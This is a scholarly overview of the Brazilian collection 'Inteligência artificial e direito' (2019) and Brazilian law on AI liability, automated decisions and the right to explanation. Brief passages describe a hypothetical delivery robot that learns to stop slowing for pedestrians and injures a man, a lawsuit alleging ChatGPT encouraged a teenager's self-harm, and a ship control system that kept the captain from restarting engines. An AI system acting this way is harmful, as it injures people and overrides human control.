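# "Inteligência Artificial e Direito" (2019), edited by Ana Frazão and Caitlin Mulholland

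## The book, its authors and the Brazilian law it starts from

*Inteligência artificial e direito* (2019) is a Brazilian collection of 29 chapters by 46 authors on the law of artificial intelligence (AI). Its subtitle, *ética, regulação e responsabilidade*, means "ethics, regulation and liability", though *responsabilidade* also covers responsibility in general. Ana Frazão and Caitlin Mulholland edited the volume, and Revista dos Tribunais, a law imprint of Thomson Reuters Brasil, published it in São Paulo. Most of the contributors are lawyers. The most common question in their chapter titles is who is responsible for harm caused by an AI system's decision.

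Both editors came to the subject from private law, which governs dealings among people and companies. Frazão is a practising lawyer and a professor of civil, commercial and economic law at the Universidade de Brasília (UnB), according to Revista CNJ's interview *Proteção de dados e inteligência artificial* (2023). Silva and Meier, in their *Interview with Professor Ana Frazão on the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, report that she also has a doctorate in commercial law and has served as director of the UnB law school and as a counsellor of CADE, the federal competition authority. Her earlier work was on companies and markets. It includes an e-book, *Constituição, Empresa e Mercado*, that she produced with graduate students from a 2016 course on the legal architecture of markets, according to the *Publications* page of GECEM, a research group on those subjects. The collection partly reflects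 this background, with two chapters each on competition law and the liability of company directors.

Mulholland teaches civil law at the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio de Janeiro (PUC-Rio). Her earlier book, *A responsabilidade civil por presunção de causalidade*, dealt with cases in which a court may presume that a defendant's activity caused the harm. AI makes such cases more common. She has since supervised Faria's master's dissertation, *A Responsabilidade Civil na Inteligência Artificial* (2022), and organised PUC-Rio's *I International Seminar on Artificial Intelligence and Law* (2024).

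Frazão and Mulholland's book is one of only two general works on AI and law among the eight books in *Inteligência Artificial* (2019), a bibliography compiled by the library of a federal appeals court, the Tribunal Regional Federal da 1ª Região. The bibliography covers publications from 2017 to October 2019. Of the other six books, two are Spanish and four are Brazilian works on narrower subjects: legal marketing, digital lawyering, self-driving vehicles in criminal law, and ethics and privacy in a hyperconnected society. The other general work, Hartmann Peixoto and Silva's *Inteligência artificial e direito* (2019), has the same main title and is 150 pages long. It explains what AI and machine learning are, describes how law firms and courts might use them, and ends with a method for running research projects that bring lawyers and programmers together. It has no chapter on liability.

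The court library's list does not cover all Brazilian publications, but it shows that others had already written about the topic. It includes a 2005 article introducing AI and law, and a 2019 article on AI and liability by Gustavo Tepedino and Rodrigo da Guia Silva, who also wrote for the collection. Frazão and Mulholland seem to have been the first in Brazil to cover AI across many branches of law in a single volume, which gave liability the largest share. Longer treatments of particular branches soon followed. Filipe Medon, one of the collection's 46 contributors, devoted the 448 pages of *Inteligência Artificial e Responsabilidade Civil* (2020) to civil liability alone, and Freitas and Freitas (2020), in *Direito e inteligência artificial*, approached AI from public and administrative law.

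### Three parts, 29 chapters

Part I has eleven chapters on understanding AI and on the conditions for controlling and regulating it. Nilton Correia da Silva, who teaches software engineering at UnB, opens with a technical introduction that ends with two challenges, intelligibility and durability. Fabro Steibel, Victor Vicente and Diego de Jesus survey past, present and future uses of AI. Carlos Affonso Souza and Jordan de Oliveira discuss the hopes and disappointments it has raised in fields from health and policing to sexual relations. Andriei Gutierrez writes about trust and whether anyone can audit an AI system, and Italo Vega about rational decision-making and the need for agents outside the machine. The remaining chapters turn to law. Eduardo Magrani, Priscilla Silva and Rafael Viola write about ethics and responsibility, Wilson Engelmann and Deivid Werner about the work of advocates,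 and Fabrício Polido about international and national regulation. The last three chapters all draw on data protection law. Bruno Bioni and Maria Luciano discuss the precautionary principle, Alexandre Veronese and two co-authors discuss a proposed right to "fair and reasonable inferences", and Mulholland and Isabella Frajhof discuss the right to explanation.

The eleven chapters of Part II concern the responsibility of those who create and use AI systems. Tepedino and Guia Silva go through the elements of civil liability, Mulholland takes up decisions that a system makes without human involvement, and Luciana Xavier and Mayara Spaler propose a segregated fund, meaning assets kept legally apart to pay victims. Chiara de Teffé and Medon write on company directors who rely on AI, and so does Frazão. The rest of the part moves away from private damages:

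- administrative penalties for companies whose systems break the rules (Miriam Wimmer)
- competition law, including collusion through pricing algorithms (Eduardo Saad-Diniz and Juliana Domingues; Amanda Athayde and Marcelo Guimarães)
- labour law (Teresa Coelho Moreira)
- consumer law (Gilberto Almeida)
- insurance (Ernesto Tzirulnik and Vítor Boaventura)

Part III covers seven specific uses of AI. Rodrigo Gomes writes on self-driving cars. Fabricio Braz and Leandro Moreira write on the electricity sector, with sections on electric vehicles, smart grids and households that both produce and consume power. Angelo de Carvalho writes on capital markets, discussing high-frequency trading and spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. Guilherme Martins discusses geopricing and geoblocking, where a seller changes the price or refuses the sale based on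 the buyer's location. Victoria de Sulocki writes on algorithms in criminal justice, Carolina Braga on predictive policing, and Natália Chaves and Marcelo Féres on anti-corruption compliance.

Part II is the longest, at about 270 pages in the first edition, compared with about 255 for Part I and 150 for Part III. The division is loose, so a reader interested only in liability would also need the chapters by Magrani and his co-authors in Part I and by Gomes in Part III. Few of the authors are technical, and their chapters are mostly at the front, apart from the one on electricity. The book is mainly by lawyers for lawyers, after a short introduction to the technology. No chapter is devoted to copyright or to the courts' own use of AI, which was already under way in Brazil and which Hartmann Peixoto and Silva did cover.

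### The second edition

The title page of the second edition of Frazão and Mulholland's *Inteligência artificial e direito* describes it as revised, updated and enlarged. This edition has the same 29 chapters and 46 authors, and the text is only about 20 pages longer. Fourteen of those pages are in Teffé and Medon's chapter on company directors, which grew from 24 pages to 38. They expanded their discussion of the possible routes within civil liability from about five pages to twelve. The longer chapter may well draw on a 33-page journal article that the two published on the same subject in 2020, which Teffé (2023) lists in her *Currículo Lattes*.

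The changes elsewhere are smaller. Veronese and his co-authors extended their account of European Union policy from six pages to ten. Wimmer kept the same length but put question marks after two of the solutions in her headings, so "strict liability" became "strict liability?". She also added to a third heading the criteria for a possible new statute: the nature of the risks, the degree of opacity and the level of human supervision. The chapters by Tepedino and Guia Silva, by Mulholland alone and by Frazão have sections of the same length in both editions. Any rewording there was probably slight, and most citations to the first edition should still hold for the second.

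The second edition probably dates from 2020. The library of the Superior Tribunal de Justiça, Brazil's highest court for non-constitutional matters, numbered its copy directly after a volume on civil law and AI by Tepedino and Silva (2020), who signed their presentation in July of that year. This is only a hint, since a library can acquire a book late. There is no sign of a third edition.

### The law in 2019

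Brazil had no statute on AI when the book came out, so the authors had to work with general law, most of it older than the technology. They start from the Civil Code of 2002. Its ordinary rule is fault-based liability (*responsabilidade subjetiva*), under which a person must pay for harm only if they acted negligently or intentionally. The exception is strict liability (*responsabilidade objetiva*), the duty to pay without proof of fault, usually because the person created or profits from a risk. Under either rule, the victim must normally show that the defendant's conduct or activity caused the harm. Brazilian courts generally require a direct and immediate connection, a test they take from article 403 of the Code.

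Article 927 contains both regimes. Its main clause obliges anyone who causes harm by an unlawful act to repair it, and the definition of an unlawful act includes fault. The sole paragraph removes the need for fault in cases specified by statute, and also where the activity that the defendant normally carries on implies, by its nature, a risk to the rights of others. This second exception, the risk-activity clause, is important for AI because the legislature did not list the risky activities and left judges to identify them. It is not obvious whether running an AI system counts. A court might readily apply the clause to a driverless truck and not to a program that recommends music, but the clause gives little guidance on cases in between.

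Article 12 of the Consumer Code of 1990, for example, makes manufacturers, producers, builders and importers liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault, and article 14 does the same for suppliers of services. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people can legitimately expect, given how the supplier presented it, its reasonable uses and risks, and when it entered circulation. Suppliers avoid liability by proving that there was no defect, or that the consumer or a third party was solely to blame. Judges may reverse the burden of proof on other points when the consumer's account is plausible or the consumer is badly placed to prove it. Bystanders injured by a defective product count as consumers for this purpose. Independent professionals such as doctors are liable only for fault.

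These provisions do not expressly address development risk, the risk that a product has a defect that the state of science could not reveal when it was put on the market. This gap was controversial long before AI. The Consumer Code does not list development risk among the supplier's defences, which suggests that the supplier is liable. But the Code also refers to the time when the product was put into circulation, which lets suppliers argue that an undiscoverable flaw was not a defect. Mulholland discusses development risk for AI in her chapter, according to Ribeiro (2022).

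The newest statute the authors had to work with was the LGPD, Brazil's general data protection law (Law 13.709 of 2018). It governs how companies and public bodies handle personal data, and it gives people the right to request a review of automated decisions. Its main provisions came into force only in September 2020, so the first edition discusses a law that no court had yet applied in any substantial way.

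Machine learning is hard to fit into the liability rules because of how developers build these systems. In conventional software, a programmer writes the rule that the machine follows, whereas in machine learning the developer supplies examples and a procedure that adjusts a large set of numbers until the outputs fit the examples well enough. The resulting rule is spread across those numbers, and often not even the developer can read it. This is the main source of opacity, the difficulty of finding out why an AI system produced a given result. Trade secrecy is another source, because a company that can explain its system may refuse to do so.

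Suppose a hospital uses such a system to read X-rays, and it misses a tumour. If the claim depends on fault, the patient has to show that somebody was negligent, yet the developer may have tested the system carefully and the doctor may have had good reason to trust it. Under strict liability, the patient doesn't have to prove negligence but may still have to show that the error, and not the disease or a later delay, caused the injury. It can also be hard to tell who caused the error when a data supplier, a developer, a hospital and a doctor are all involved. Showing that the system was defective may be difficult too, because a system that finds 97 tumours in 100 may be safer than most radiologists and still miss this patient's tumour while working exactly as its maker intended. If the developer keeps retraining it on new images after the sale, there is no longer one obvious moment of circulation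 at which to judge the safety that people could expect of it.

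## Ethics and regulation: precaution, explanation and discrimination

The patient with the missed tumour has an injury to sue over, but many people disadvantaged by automated decisions do not. Suppose a bank refuses a shop assistant a loan of R$20,000 based on a model that uses several hundred signals, including the many defaults in her district and her habit of topping up her phone in small amounts. She may never learn why she was refused, and a court would struggle to put a figure on her loss. Several contributors to the collection therefore looked for controls that work before or without a damages claim, and most of them looked in data protection law.

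### Precaution through data protection law

Under the precautionary principle, a serious but uncertain risk can justify protective measures before anyone has proved harm. The principle comes from environmental law, where regulators often have to decide about a chemical before the science is settled. In its milder versions, uncertainty is no excuse for doing nothing. Stricter versions require whoever introduces a technology to show that it is safe enough.

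Bruno Bioni and Maria Luciano ask whether data protection laws could bring the precautionary principle into AI regulation. Their chapter considers three ways they might do so: accountability for risk, impact reports and the review of automated decisions.

The LGPD's accountability principle already requires companies that process personal data to be able to show that they have taken effective measures to comply with the law. Before launch, the bank would have to identify how its model might treat people unfairly and record what it did in response. But the duty is very general, and the law does not specify how much evidence of fairness is enough.

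An impact report is more concrete, because in it the company describes any processing that could endanger civil liberties or fundamental rights, together with its safeguards. Bioni and Luciano discuss these reports as part of the question of how strongly the precautionary principle applies. A report is a weak measure that changes little if the bank only has to write and file it, but a strong one if the bank must hold back its model until it has shown that refusals in poor districts reflect a real difference in repayment, since this moves the burden of proof to the bank. The LGPD is closer to the weak version. Article 38 allows the national data protection authority, the ANPD, to order a report, but a company can launch its system without one.

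Bioni and Luciano also treat precaution as a rationale for the right to explanation. A review comes after the decision, but it may still serve as a precaution because a model repeats its mistakes. If the review finds that the model refused the shop assistant because of a faulty signal, the bank can correct the model before it refuses thousands of others.

Their borderline case is recognition technologies, which they discuss at slightly greater length than the three routes combined. The argument for acting early is stronger for facial recognition than for loans, because the technology can identify people who never applied for anything and a false match can lead to an arrest. The LGPD gives biometric data extra protection but exempts processing solely for public security, which covers much police use of cameras. Data protection law is therefore a poor way to apply precaution to such uses, however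 well it may work for banks.

Another general difficulty with precaution is that holding back a technology has its own risks. Without the model, the bank would return to loan officers, who have their own prejudices, and some applicants the model would have approved would be refused loans. The precautionary principle seems easier to defend as a demand for evidence before launch than as a reason to prohibit automated lending.

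### Article 20 and the right to explanation

Article 20 of the LGPD gives people the right to request a review of decisions that a company or public body makes solely by automated processing of personal data, if those decisions affect their interests. It expressly includes decisions that define a person's personal, professional, consumer or credit profile. On request, the company or public body must provide clear and adequate information about the criteria and procedures it used, subject to commercial and industrial secrecy. If it withholds this information as secret, the ANPD may audit the system for discrimination.

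Borrowers already had some of this protection before the LGPD. Monteiro (2018), in *Existe um direito à explicação na Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados*, looked for a right to explanation in the LGPD, consumer law, the credit-register statute and higher-court rulings. The Superior Tribunal de Justiça had held that lenders may score consumers without their consent, but that consumers may ask which personal information went into the score and where it came from. The shop assistant could therefore already have asked about the phone data. Article 20 extends this right beyond credit and adds the review.

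The version of the article that Congress passed in 2018 required a natural person to carry out the review. A provisional measure removed that requirement in December 2018. Congress restored it when converting the measure into Law 13.853 of 2019, but President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the requirement. *Direito à explicação e proteção de dados pessoais nas decisões por algoritmos* (Frajhof, 2022) reproduces his reasons, which were largely about lending. He argued that human review would make the business models of many companies, especially start-ups, unworkable, and would harm credit-risk analysis and the supply of credit, with effects on inflation and monetary policy. Because of the veto, the bank can answer a request for review by running another program.

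Frajhof, whose doctoral thesis Mulholland supervised, doubts that such a review is worth much. She illustrates this with a Brazilian case that Facebook's Oversight Board decided in January 2021. A classifier had removed an Instagram post about breast cancer because it showed nipples, although the platform's rules allowed nudity for medical and educational purposes. The board recommended that Facebook tell users when a decision was automated and let them appeal it to a human being.

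Human review can also be a formality. The EU's former advisory body on data protection warned companies against fabricating human involvement, and said that a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The LGPD does not define "solely", so it is unclear whether article 20 would still apply if a clerk approved every output of the bank's model.

Mulholland and Isabella Frajhof use a European dispute to discuss the right to explanation. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which strongly influenced the LGPD, prohibits solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and explicit consent. It also entitles people to meaningful information about the logic involved. The word "explanation" appears only in a recital, a part of the preamble that guides interpretation.

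In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote as if the GDPR plainly contained a right to explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied that it did not. They argued that the regulation required a company to explain how its system works in general, which it can do before any decision, but not why the system reached a particular decision, which it can explain only afterwards. On their reading, the bank would have to disclose what kinds of data its model uses, but not how much the phone top-ups counted against this applicant.

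Frajhof sets out why Selbst and Powles disagreed. They held that information is meaningful only if a person without technical training can use it to exercise other rights, such as contesting a decision or detecting discrimination. They therefore saw no reason to fix in advance which type of explanation a company must give. They also argued that a company can explain individual results because a model gives the same output for the same input. Frajhof objects that models may change as they learn, and that even a fixed model may be too complex to understand. She is right about the difficulty of understanding a model, but the bank can still usefully test a fixed one by running the application again with a different address and seeing whether the answer changes.

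Since then the Court of Justice of the European Union has mostly supported a right to explanation. In February 2025 it ruled on a case in which a phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula would not be enough.

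The Brazilian text is clearer, because article 20 itself requires information about the criteria and procedures used for the decision. Frajhof concludes in the thesis that Brazilian law contains a right to explanation. She describes it as a set of powers to request a review, obtain information, petition the ANPD and, in some cases, object to the processing. She sees general and specific explanations as complementary.

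The thesis also draws on the 2019 chapter to describe the right's limits. Mulholland and Frajhof noted there that article 20 permits automated decisions that the GDPR would in principle forbid, and that a review need not change the result. They were also concerned that the ANPD may audit but does not have to, which gives companies some incentive to plead secrecy and hope to avoid an audit. It is unclear whether the ANPD could audit a company that pleaded technical difficulty instead.

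Scholars disagree about how far the European debate should guide Brazil. Frajhof expects it to influence the reading of article 20. Almada and Maranhão, in *Artificial intelligence regulation in Brazil*, argue that the LGPD's rules on automated decisions differ in outline from those of other jurisdictions, notably the EU. The difference can favour the applicant, who needs to show only that the decision affects her interests, a lower threshold than the EU's requirement of a legal or similarly significant effect.

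### Fair and reasonable inferences

Suppose the bank fully explains that its model lowered the shop assistant's score because people who top up their phones in small amounts default more often. She has never missed a payment, so her complaint is now about the inference itself. A right to explanation does not let her demand a better inference.

*Artificial intelligence, Digital Single Market and the proposal of a right* (Veronese, Silveira and Lemos, 2019), the English version of their chapter, takes up this problem under European law. The right to reasonable inferences, first proposed by Wachter and Mittelstadt, would require a company to justify high-risk inferences in advance by showing that the data are an acceptable basis for them, that the inferences are relevant to the decision, and that the methods are accurate and statistically reliable. The person concerned could later challenge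 an inference as unreasonable.

The chapter sets out five recommendations from that proposal. Legal protection should extend beyond personal data to identity, reputation, self-image and autonomy. It should depend more on the purpose and impact of the analysis than on how companies collected the data. Regulators should also assess the risks of profiles built from anonymised data, and companies should vet new data sources, such as mouse movements, before using them on a large scale. The last recommendation is the right to challenge. Veronese and colleagues observe that protecting people who cannot be identified sounds contradictory at first, and compare it to protecting diffuse rights, which belong to a group rather than to any one person.

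For the loan, this would require the bank to show before launch that phone top-ups predict default well enough and are a proper basis for judging borrowers. After refusing the loan, the bank would also have to let the shop assistant respond with her repayment record. This goes further than article 20, which entitles her to know the criteria but doesn't require them to be good.

It could still fail her. As Veronese and colleagues acknowledge, the right to challenge would not oblige the bank to change its assessment. It would open a dialogue, but the bank could take part without reconsidering its decision. "Reasonable" is also a hard standard to apply, since a signal may be statistically sound for a group but wrong about a particular member.

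Veronese and colleagues were generally pessimistic about what law can do in advance, because they saw legal rules as operating mostly after the event, whereas software constrains people from the start. They thought it almost impossible to limit the creation of programs by abstract rules, and expected bans on particular uses to come only after the damage. Effective prevention, in their view, would need ethical principles and better technical auditing. This part of the chapter has aged less well, since the EU's AI Act of 2024 prohibits some practices outright. The Act also treats most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, with duties that apply before the systems reach the market. It is too early to tell how well those duties work.

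### Predictive policing and three layers of bias

Veronese and colleagues conclude that law by itself cannot stop learning algorithms from perpetuating the discrimination in their data. Carolina Braga's chapter is about this problem in policing. She distinguishes place-based systems, which forecast where crime will occur, from person-based systems, which assess individuals. A bad forecast may bring more patrols and searches to everyone who lives in an area, while a bad score can affect one person wherever they go.

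Braga divides bias into three layers, starting with the fairness of the algorithm. Reasonable measures of this fairness can conflict. Suppose one group of 1,000 people includes 500 future offenders and another group of 1,000 includes 200. A system finds 80% of the offenders in each group, and 80% of the people it flags in each group are offenders. It will wrongly flag 100 of the 500 innocent people in the first group, or 20%, but only 40 of the 800 in the second, or 5%. The flags are equally reliable for both groups, yet an innocent member of the first is four times as likely to be flagged. Better programming cannot remove this difference without making the groups unequal in some other way.

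The quality of the data is another problem. Police records show only the crimes that the police found out about, which depends partly on where they looked. If two districts have the same amount of drug dealing but officers patrol only one, the records will make that district look worse. A place-based system then sends more patrols there, and they record more crime. This process may partly explain the figures of 500 and 200 offenders in the example above.

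Braga's last layer concerns the conceptual problems of using autonomous decisions at all. Even if the algorithm is fair and the records are accurate, one can object to treating a person as a suspect because of what similar people did. This layer seems the most important for person-based systems, because testing cannot resolve the objection. The objection also has some force against the bank, although lenders have always judged applicants partly by group statistics, and a refused loan is less serious than a police search.

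Explanations are harder to obtain in predictive policing than in lending because the LGPD exempts public security. Gonçalves (2022) examined the GDPR, the EU directive on police data, the LGPD and a Brazilian draft law on data in criminal matters. Although the operative texts do not contain the word "explanation", Gonçalves concluded that people affected by predictive policing should receive a clear explanation and be able to contest the decision and obtain human intervention.

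### From principles to audits

Andriei Gutierrez's chapter begins with whether an AI system can be trusted, then moves to accountability, auditability and the right to human review. This order makes sense because an auditor can't check principles such as fairness and transparency until someone turns them into tests and records. The bank might test fairness by comparing refusal rates and errors between districts. For transparency, it might document what data the developers used and where the model performs badly. For accountability, it might log each decision with the name of the manager responsible.

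Such audits run into practical problems. The bank knows which approved borrowers defaulted, but not whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it cannot easily measure how often it refuses people wrongly. To test for racial discrimination, it would need data on race, which it may not have and which the LGPD treats as sensitive. An auditor who sees only the bank's summary may miss both problems. Frajhof therefore recommends combining impact reports and codes of conduct before use with audits, documentation and technical methods of explanation afterwards.

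### Article 20 in 2025 and 2026

The courts have begun to apply article 20 outside lending. In 2024 the Superior Tribunal de Justiça ruled on a ride-hailing platform's deactivation of a driver's account. It held that drivers can seek a review of such automated decisions, but that a platform may suspend an account immediately if the driver's conduct is serious enough.

Detailed regulation is taking longer. ANPD's *Balanço da Agenda Regulatória 2025–2026* (August 2026) includes an AI project that is to consider how to interpret article 20, following a call for public contributions in November 2024. A separate project on individuals' rights also covers the article, and others deal with impact reports, high-risk processing and biometric data. The ANPD carried all of these over from its 2023–2024 agenda. A project on the use of personal data to protect credit, which could matter most to the shop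 assistant, is in the lowest of four priority groups. Miriam Wimmer, who wrote the collection's chapter on administrative penalties, is now an ANPD director.

ANPD (2025) also proposed individuals' rights and AI as two of its four enforcement themes for 2026–2027. More enforcement would help, but inspectors need to know what counts as a solely automated decision and how much information is "clear and adequate". Freire, Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *Implicações do uso de inteligência artificial à proteção de dados pessoais*, find that the lack of clear definitions still limits the rights to explanation and review. For now, an applicant who asks why the bank refused her a R$20,000 loan depends largely on the bank's own reading of article 20, unless she is willing to go to the ANPD or to court.

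## Liability for harm caused by AI systems

Reviews and audits may prevent some harm, but they don't determine who pays when a machine injures someone. Contributors to the collection disagree about whether Brazil's existing liability rules are enough to determine this when a system acts in a way nobody foresaw.

Suppose a delivery company in Curitiba buys 40 pavement robots, each weighing 35 kg. When the manufacturer sells them, they stop for anyone in their way. But they keep learning from their own deliveries, and over eight months one of them learns not to slow down for people, because most step aside and it arrives sooner. It then hits a 78-year-old man who can't move quickly enough, and breaks his hip. Nobody programmed this behaviour, and neither company had noticed it.

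### The case for the existing rules

In *Desafios da inteligência artificial em matéria de responsabilidade civil*, Tepedino and Silva (2019) argue that courts can decide cases of harm caused by AI under existing law. The headings of this journal article closely match those of their chapter in the book. They were responding to calls for a separate "law of robotics" and to a 2017 resolution in which the European Parliament held that existing rules would not cover harm from robots that learn, because their behaviour is partly unpredictable. Tepedino and Silva object that a separate branch of law would cut AI cases off from the principles that govern all other injuries. They also think that constant talk of gaps in the law harms victims by suggesting that it does not protect them. They accept that new legislation may sometimes be indispensable, but do not think every new question requires it.

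Tepedino and Silva begin with unforeseeable harm. The Italian and French civil codes generally limit damages for breach of contract to losses that the parties could have foreseen. Brazil has no such general rule, but it applies one to international sales under a United Nations convention. Tepedino and Silva therefore suggest that the unpredictability of AI may be a "false problem" if lawyers frame it badly. A court needs to know who caused the harm, and who bears the risk under the law or a contract. On this view, a company does not escape liability merely by showing that nobody predicted what a robot would learn. Unpredictability still matters later in the analysis, because it is hard to call someone negligent for failing to prevent what they could not foresee.

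The causal link is harder to establish. Tepedino and Silva discuss a smart smoke detector that sends no alert while a building burns down. The fault could lie with the shop that sold it, the developers of its data or communications software, or the internet provider. They apply the usual Brazilian test of direct and immediate cause, refined to require that the harm be a necessary effect of the cause. A remote cause can still count unless another cause intervenes that could produce the harm. Tepedino and Silva would apply the courts' existing doctrine on several causes acting together to networks of systems, and the doctrine on acts of third parties to hackers.

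The test works fairly well against the delivery company, which put the robot on the pavement where it hit the man. Learning is part of how the robot works, so treating that learning as an outside cause would be odd, though a hacker who had taken control might be one. It is less clear how to divide the loss between the delivery company and the manufacturer. Tepedino and Silva leave the choice among several causes to the judge.

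Finally, a court must choose between fault-based and strict liability. If fault is required, Tepedino and Silva think the court should examine the conduct of the people responsible for the system, since a robot has no legal personality. They mention a minority proposal by the American law professor Ryan Abbott that a supplier be liable only for negligence if it can show that its system was safer than a reasonable person. Most writers prefer strict liability, and Tepedino and Silva agree that the Civil Code's risk-activity clause is the right basis in principle. But they warn against applying it to everything that uses AI and want courts to examine each activity and system in context.

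Driverless cars may reduce the total number of accidents and still injure people whom no human driver would have hit, for example after a hacker's attack. The article reports the view that this specific danger can make the activity risky even if roads become safer overall. A court could apply the same reasoning to the robots, which may replace more dangerous motorcycles but bring 35 kg machines onto the pavement.

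The injured man could also sue the manufacturer under the Consumer Code, which protects bystanders. Tepedino and Silva point out that the Code already covers the various suppliers in the chain, so holding a software developer liable would not be new in Brazil. The manufacturer would reply that the robot stopped for everyone on the day it was sold. The man's best answer is that the robot was already capable of learning not to stop when it was sold, and that people can legitimately expect a limit on such learning. This argument seems persuasive, but it depends on how a judge interprets the Code's expectation of safety, which the legislature wrote for products that stay the same.

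### Mulholland and development risk

Caitlin Mulholland's chapter is about full automation, where people delegate the whole decision to a system. According to Ribeiro's 2022 dissertation, which quotes the chapter, she suggests reviving the theory of development risk as a basis for the liability of businesses that develop or exploit AI. She justifies this with social solidarity, the principle that members of a society should share certain burdens.

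Tepedino and Silva describe development risk in its usual role, as a defence in which a developer argues that it used the safest technology known to science at the time. Mulholland instead treats the same risk as a reason to make the business pay, because some defects will escape even the best testing, and it is fairer for those who brought the technology into use to bear the loss than for the people it harmed.

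The headings of her chapter in Frazão and Mulholland pair this argument with the idea of unjust harm. Under this idea, a lawyer asks whether the law should leave the victim to bear the loss, rather than whether the defendant did something wrong. The man with the broken hip was only walking slowly, so his harm can be unjust even if neither company was at fault.

Under Mulholland's approach, the manufacturer would be liable as the developer, and the delivery company as the business using the robot commercially. The man would not have to show that either had been careless, and the manufacturer could not defend itself by arguing that science could not have revealed the danger when the robot was sold. But development risk fits this example imperfectly, because it concerns defects already present at the time of sale, and this robot learned its dangerous behaviour eight months later. The manufacturer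 also knew that a learning robot might develop dangerous behaviour, even if it could not predict which. This looks more like a known risk that the manufacturer chose to take, and a court might reach the same result without the development risk theory.

European law has moved some way in Mulholland's direction. The EU's 2024 product liability directive, which Fragoso (2025) takes into account in a study of development risk and AI, allows member states to restrict the development-risk defence. It also requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale. This directly addresses the manufacturer's argument about the day of sale, which Brazil's Consumer Code leaves open.

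Mulholland has since moved further from Tepedino and Silva. In *A responsabilidade civil por danos em decorrência do desenvolvimento, aplicação e uso* (2026), she cites their article for the view that existing law suffices, and argues that referring courts to the existing codes is not enough. Her main concern is now causation, and she proposes "algorithmic causation", a concept she says is still under construction. A court would consider how likely the system's configuration was to cause that type of harm, whether the risk was foreseeable during development or operation, and how much each company contributed. It would not have to reconstruct exactly how the system produced the harm.

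Suppose a manufacturer's delivery robots hit 6 pedestrians per 100,000 deliveries when they keep learning, and 2 with learning switched off. Learning then accounts for about two thirds of the collisions that occur when it is on. A court could take this as good evidence against the manufacturer even if no engineer can explain what changed inside the robot. It would not show whether learning caused a particular collision, so a manufacturer that paid for all six would be paying for some that learning did not cause.

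Causation is relatively easy to establish in the robot case, because the robot visibly hit the man. Mulholland discusses a much harder case, in which the parents of an adolescent who died by suicide sued OpenAI in 2025. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to harm himself over months of conversation. She asks how far responses drawn from a probability distribution can count as the cause of a human act, and thinks that the classical theories alone cannot answer this. Tepedino and Silva's approach seems adequate for most collisions, but Mulholland's objection has more force where the harm occurs through the system's influence on someone's thinking or through a long chain of software.

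### Strict liability for complex systems

In a passage that Ribeiro quotes from their chapter, Eduardo Magrani, Priscilla Silva and Rafael Viola say that the law should look for the liability system that best protects people and their property. They consider strict liability the better choice because AI is so complex. Under that system, the injured man would not have to prove negligence, and it would not matter whether either company could have predicted what the robot learned.

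The weak point in the argument for strict liability is its reliance on complexity, because the risk-activity clause refers to risk. A chess program may be more complex than a delivery robot but is much less likely to injure anyone. Complexity is more relevant to proof, because it makes systems opaque, but that could also justify reversing the burden of proof while keeping fault as the basis of liability.

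Divino (2024), by contrast, defends fault-based liability in *Inteligência artificial, danos e responsabilidade*, arguing that there are not enough studies and data to show that AI programming is a risky activity in the legal sense. The article opens with several incidents, including a Tesla that hit a 17-year-old getting off a school bus, reportedly while on Autopilot, and a count of 736 crashes in the United States since 2019 involving Teslas in that mode. The count alone does not establish whether the activity is risky, because it leaves out how far the cars drove and how often human drivers crash over the same distance.

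Under Divino's approach, the man would have to show negligence, which may be impossible if no one expected what the robot learned. Divino also suggests that developers who program a system not to take harmful actions may break the causal link and so escape liability. The manufacturer programmed its robots to stop for pedestrians, but it would be strange to excuse the company because of a safeguard that its product then learned to ignore.

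### Making sure there is money to pay

Luciana Xavier and Mayara Spaler propose a segregated fund (*patrimônio de afetação*) for harm caused by AI, because a judgment against a bankrupt company is worth little. Faria explains that Brazilian law already allows such funds in several fields, including property development and real-estate investment, and that only creditors connected with the fund's purpose can claim against its assets.

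Suppose the delivery company sets aside R$2 million for people its robots injure, and later goes bankrupt owing R$30 million to banks. The man can recover his full R$300,000 claim from the fund. Without it, he would have to compete with the banks and might get very little.

A segregated fund normally ends when it has served its purpose, and the remaining assets return to the owner. This is a problem because robots may injure people years after the company stops using them, or victims may sue late. Faria reports that Xavier and Spaler recommend keeping the fund for at least ten years, because consumers have five years to claim under the Consumer Code.

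The cost may be a more serious difficulty, because the R$2 million would go unused in most years and a small company may not have it. Polla (2025), in an article also called *Inteligência artificial e direito*, quotes a similar objection to making robots legal persons with their own assets, namely that large minimum assets would keep small firms out of the market. Insurance is usually cheaper, since an insurer covering 4,000 robots needs much less money per robot than a company covering 40. Mulholland's chapter, as Faria quotes it, discusses compulsory insurance and compensation funds, which she considers, at first sight, the most technically suitable solutions. These arrangements can only supplement the liability rules, because none of them determines who is liable.

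### Ribeiro's criticisms

In a 2022 dissertation, Ribeiro cites Mulholland and Magrani among the scholars who have looked for solutions to the problem of AI liability. One of Ribeiro's two criticisms of the literature is that proposals often imagine robots with human-like abilities and exceptional autonomy and danger. Lawyers who are too impressed by a machine may overlook the people operating it. Ribeiro borrows a comparison from Carlos Affonso Souza and Vinicius Padrão to the "Turk", an eighteenth-century chess machine that amazed European royal courts until people learned that a human player was hidden inside.

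Mulholland could reply that her argument depends on delegation, not on whether AI systems resemble humans. The delivery robot has no significant human-like abilities, and it still did something that neither company chose. Divino describes an accident that supports this reply. In March 2019, the control system of the cruise ship Viking Sky registered too little lubricating oil and shut down the engines in heavy seas off Norway. According to Divino, the system did not let the captain restart them.

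Part of Ribeiro's point still holds. According to Divino, the engineers who wrote the ship's software had limited people to observing, so the system had as much control as the engineers chose to give it. Tepedino and Silva would probably see this as a reason to keep asking what the responsible people did.

Ribeiro's main criticism is that writers treat AI as a single thing and ignore differences in use, complexity and risk. The criticism applies more to Magrani and his co-authors than to Tepedino and Silva, who insist on examining each activity. Polla, who largely follows Tepedino and Silva, also doubts that an injury from a driverless car is comparable to harm from a voice assistant that answers questions.

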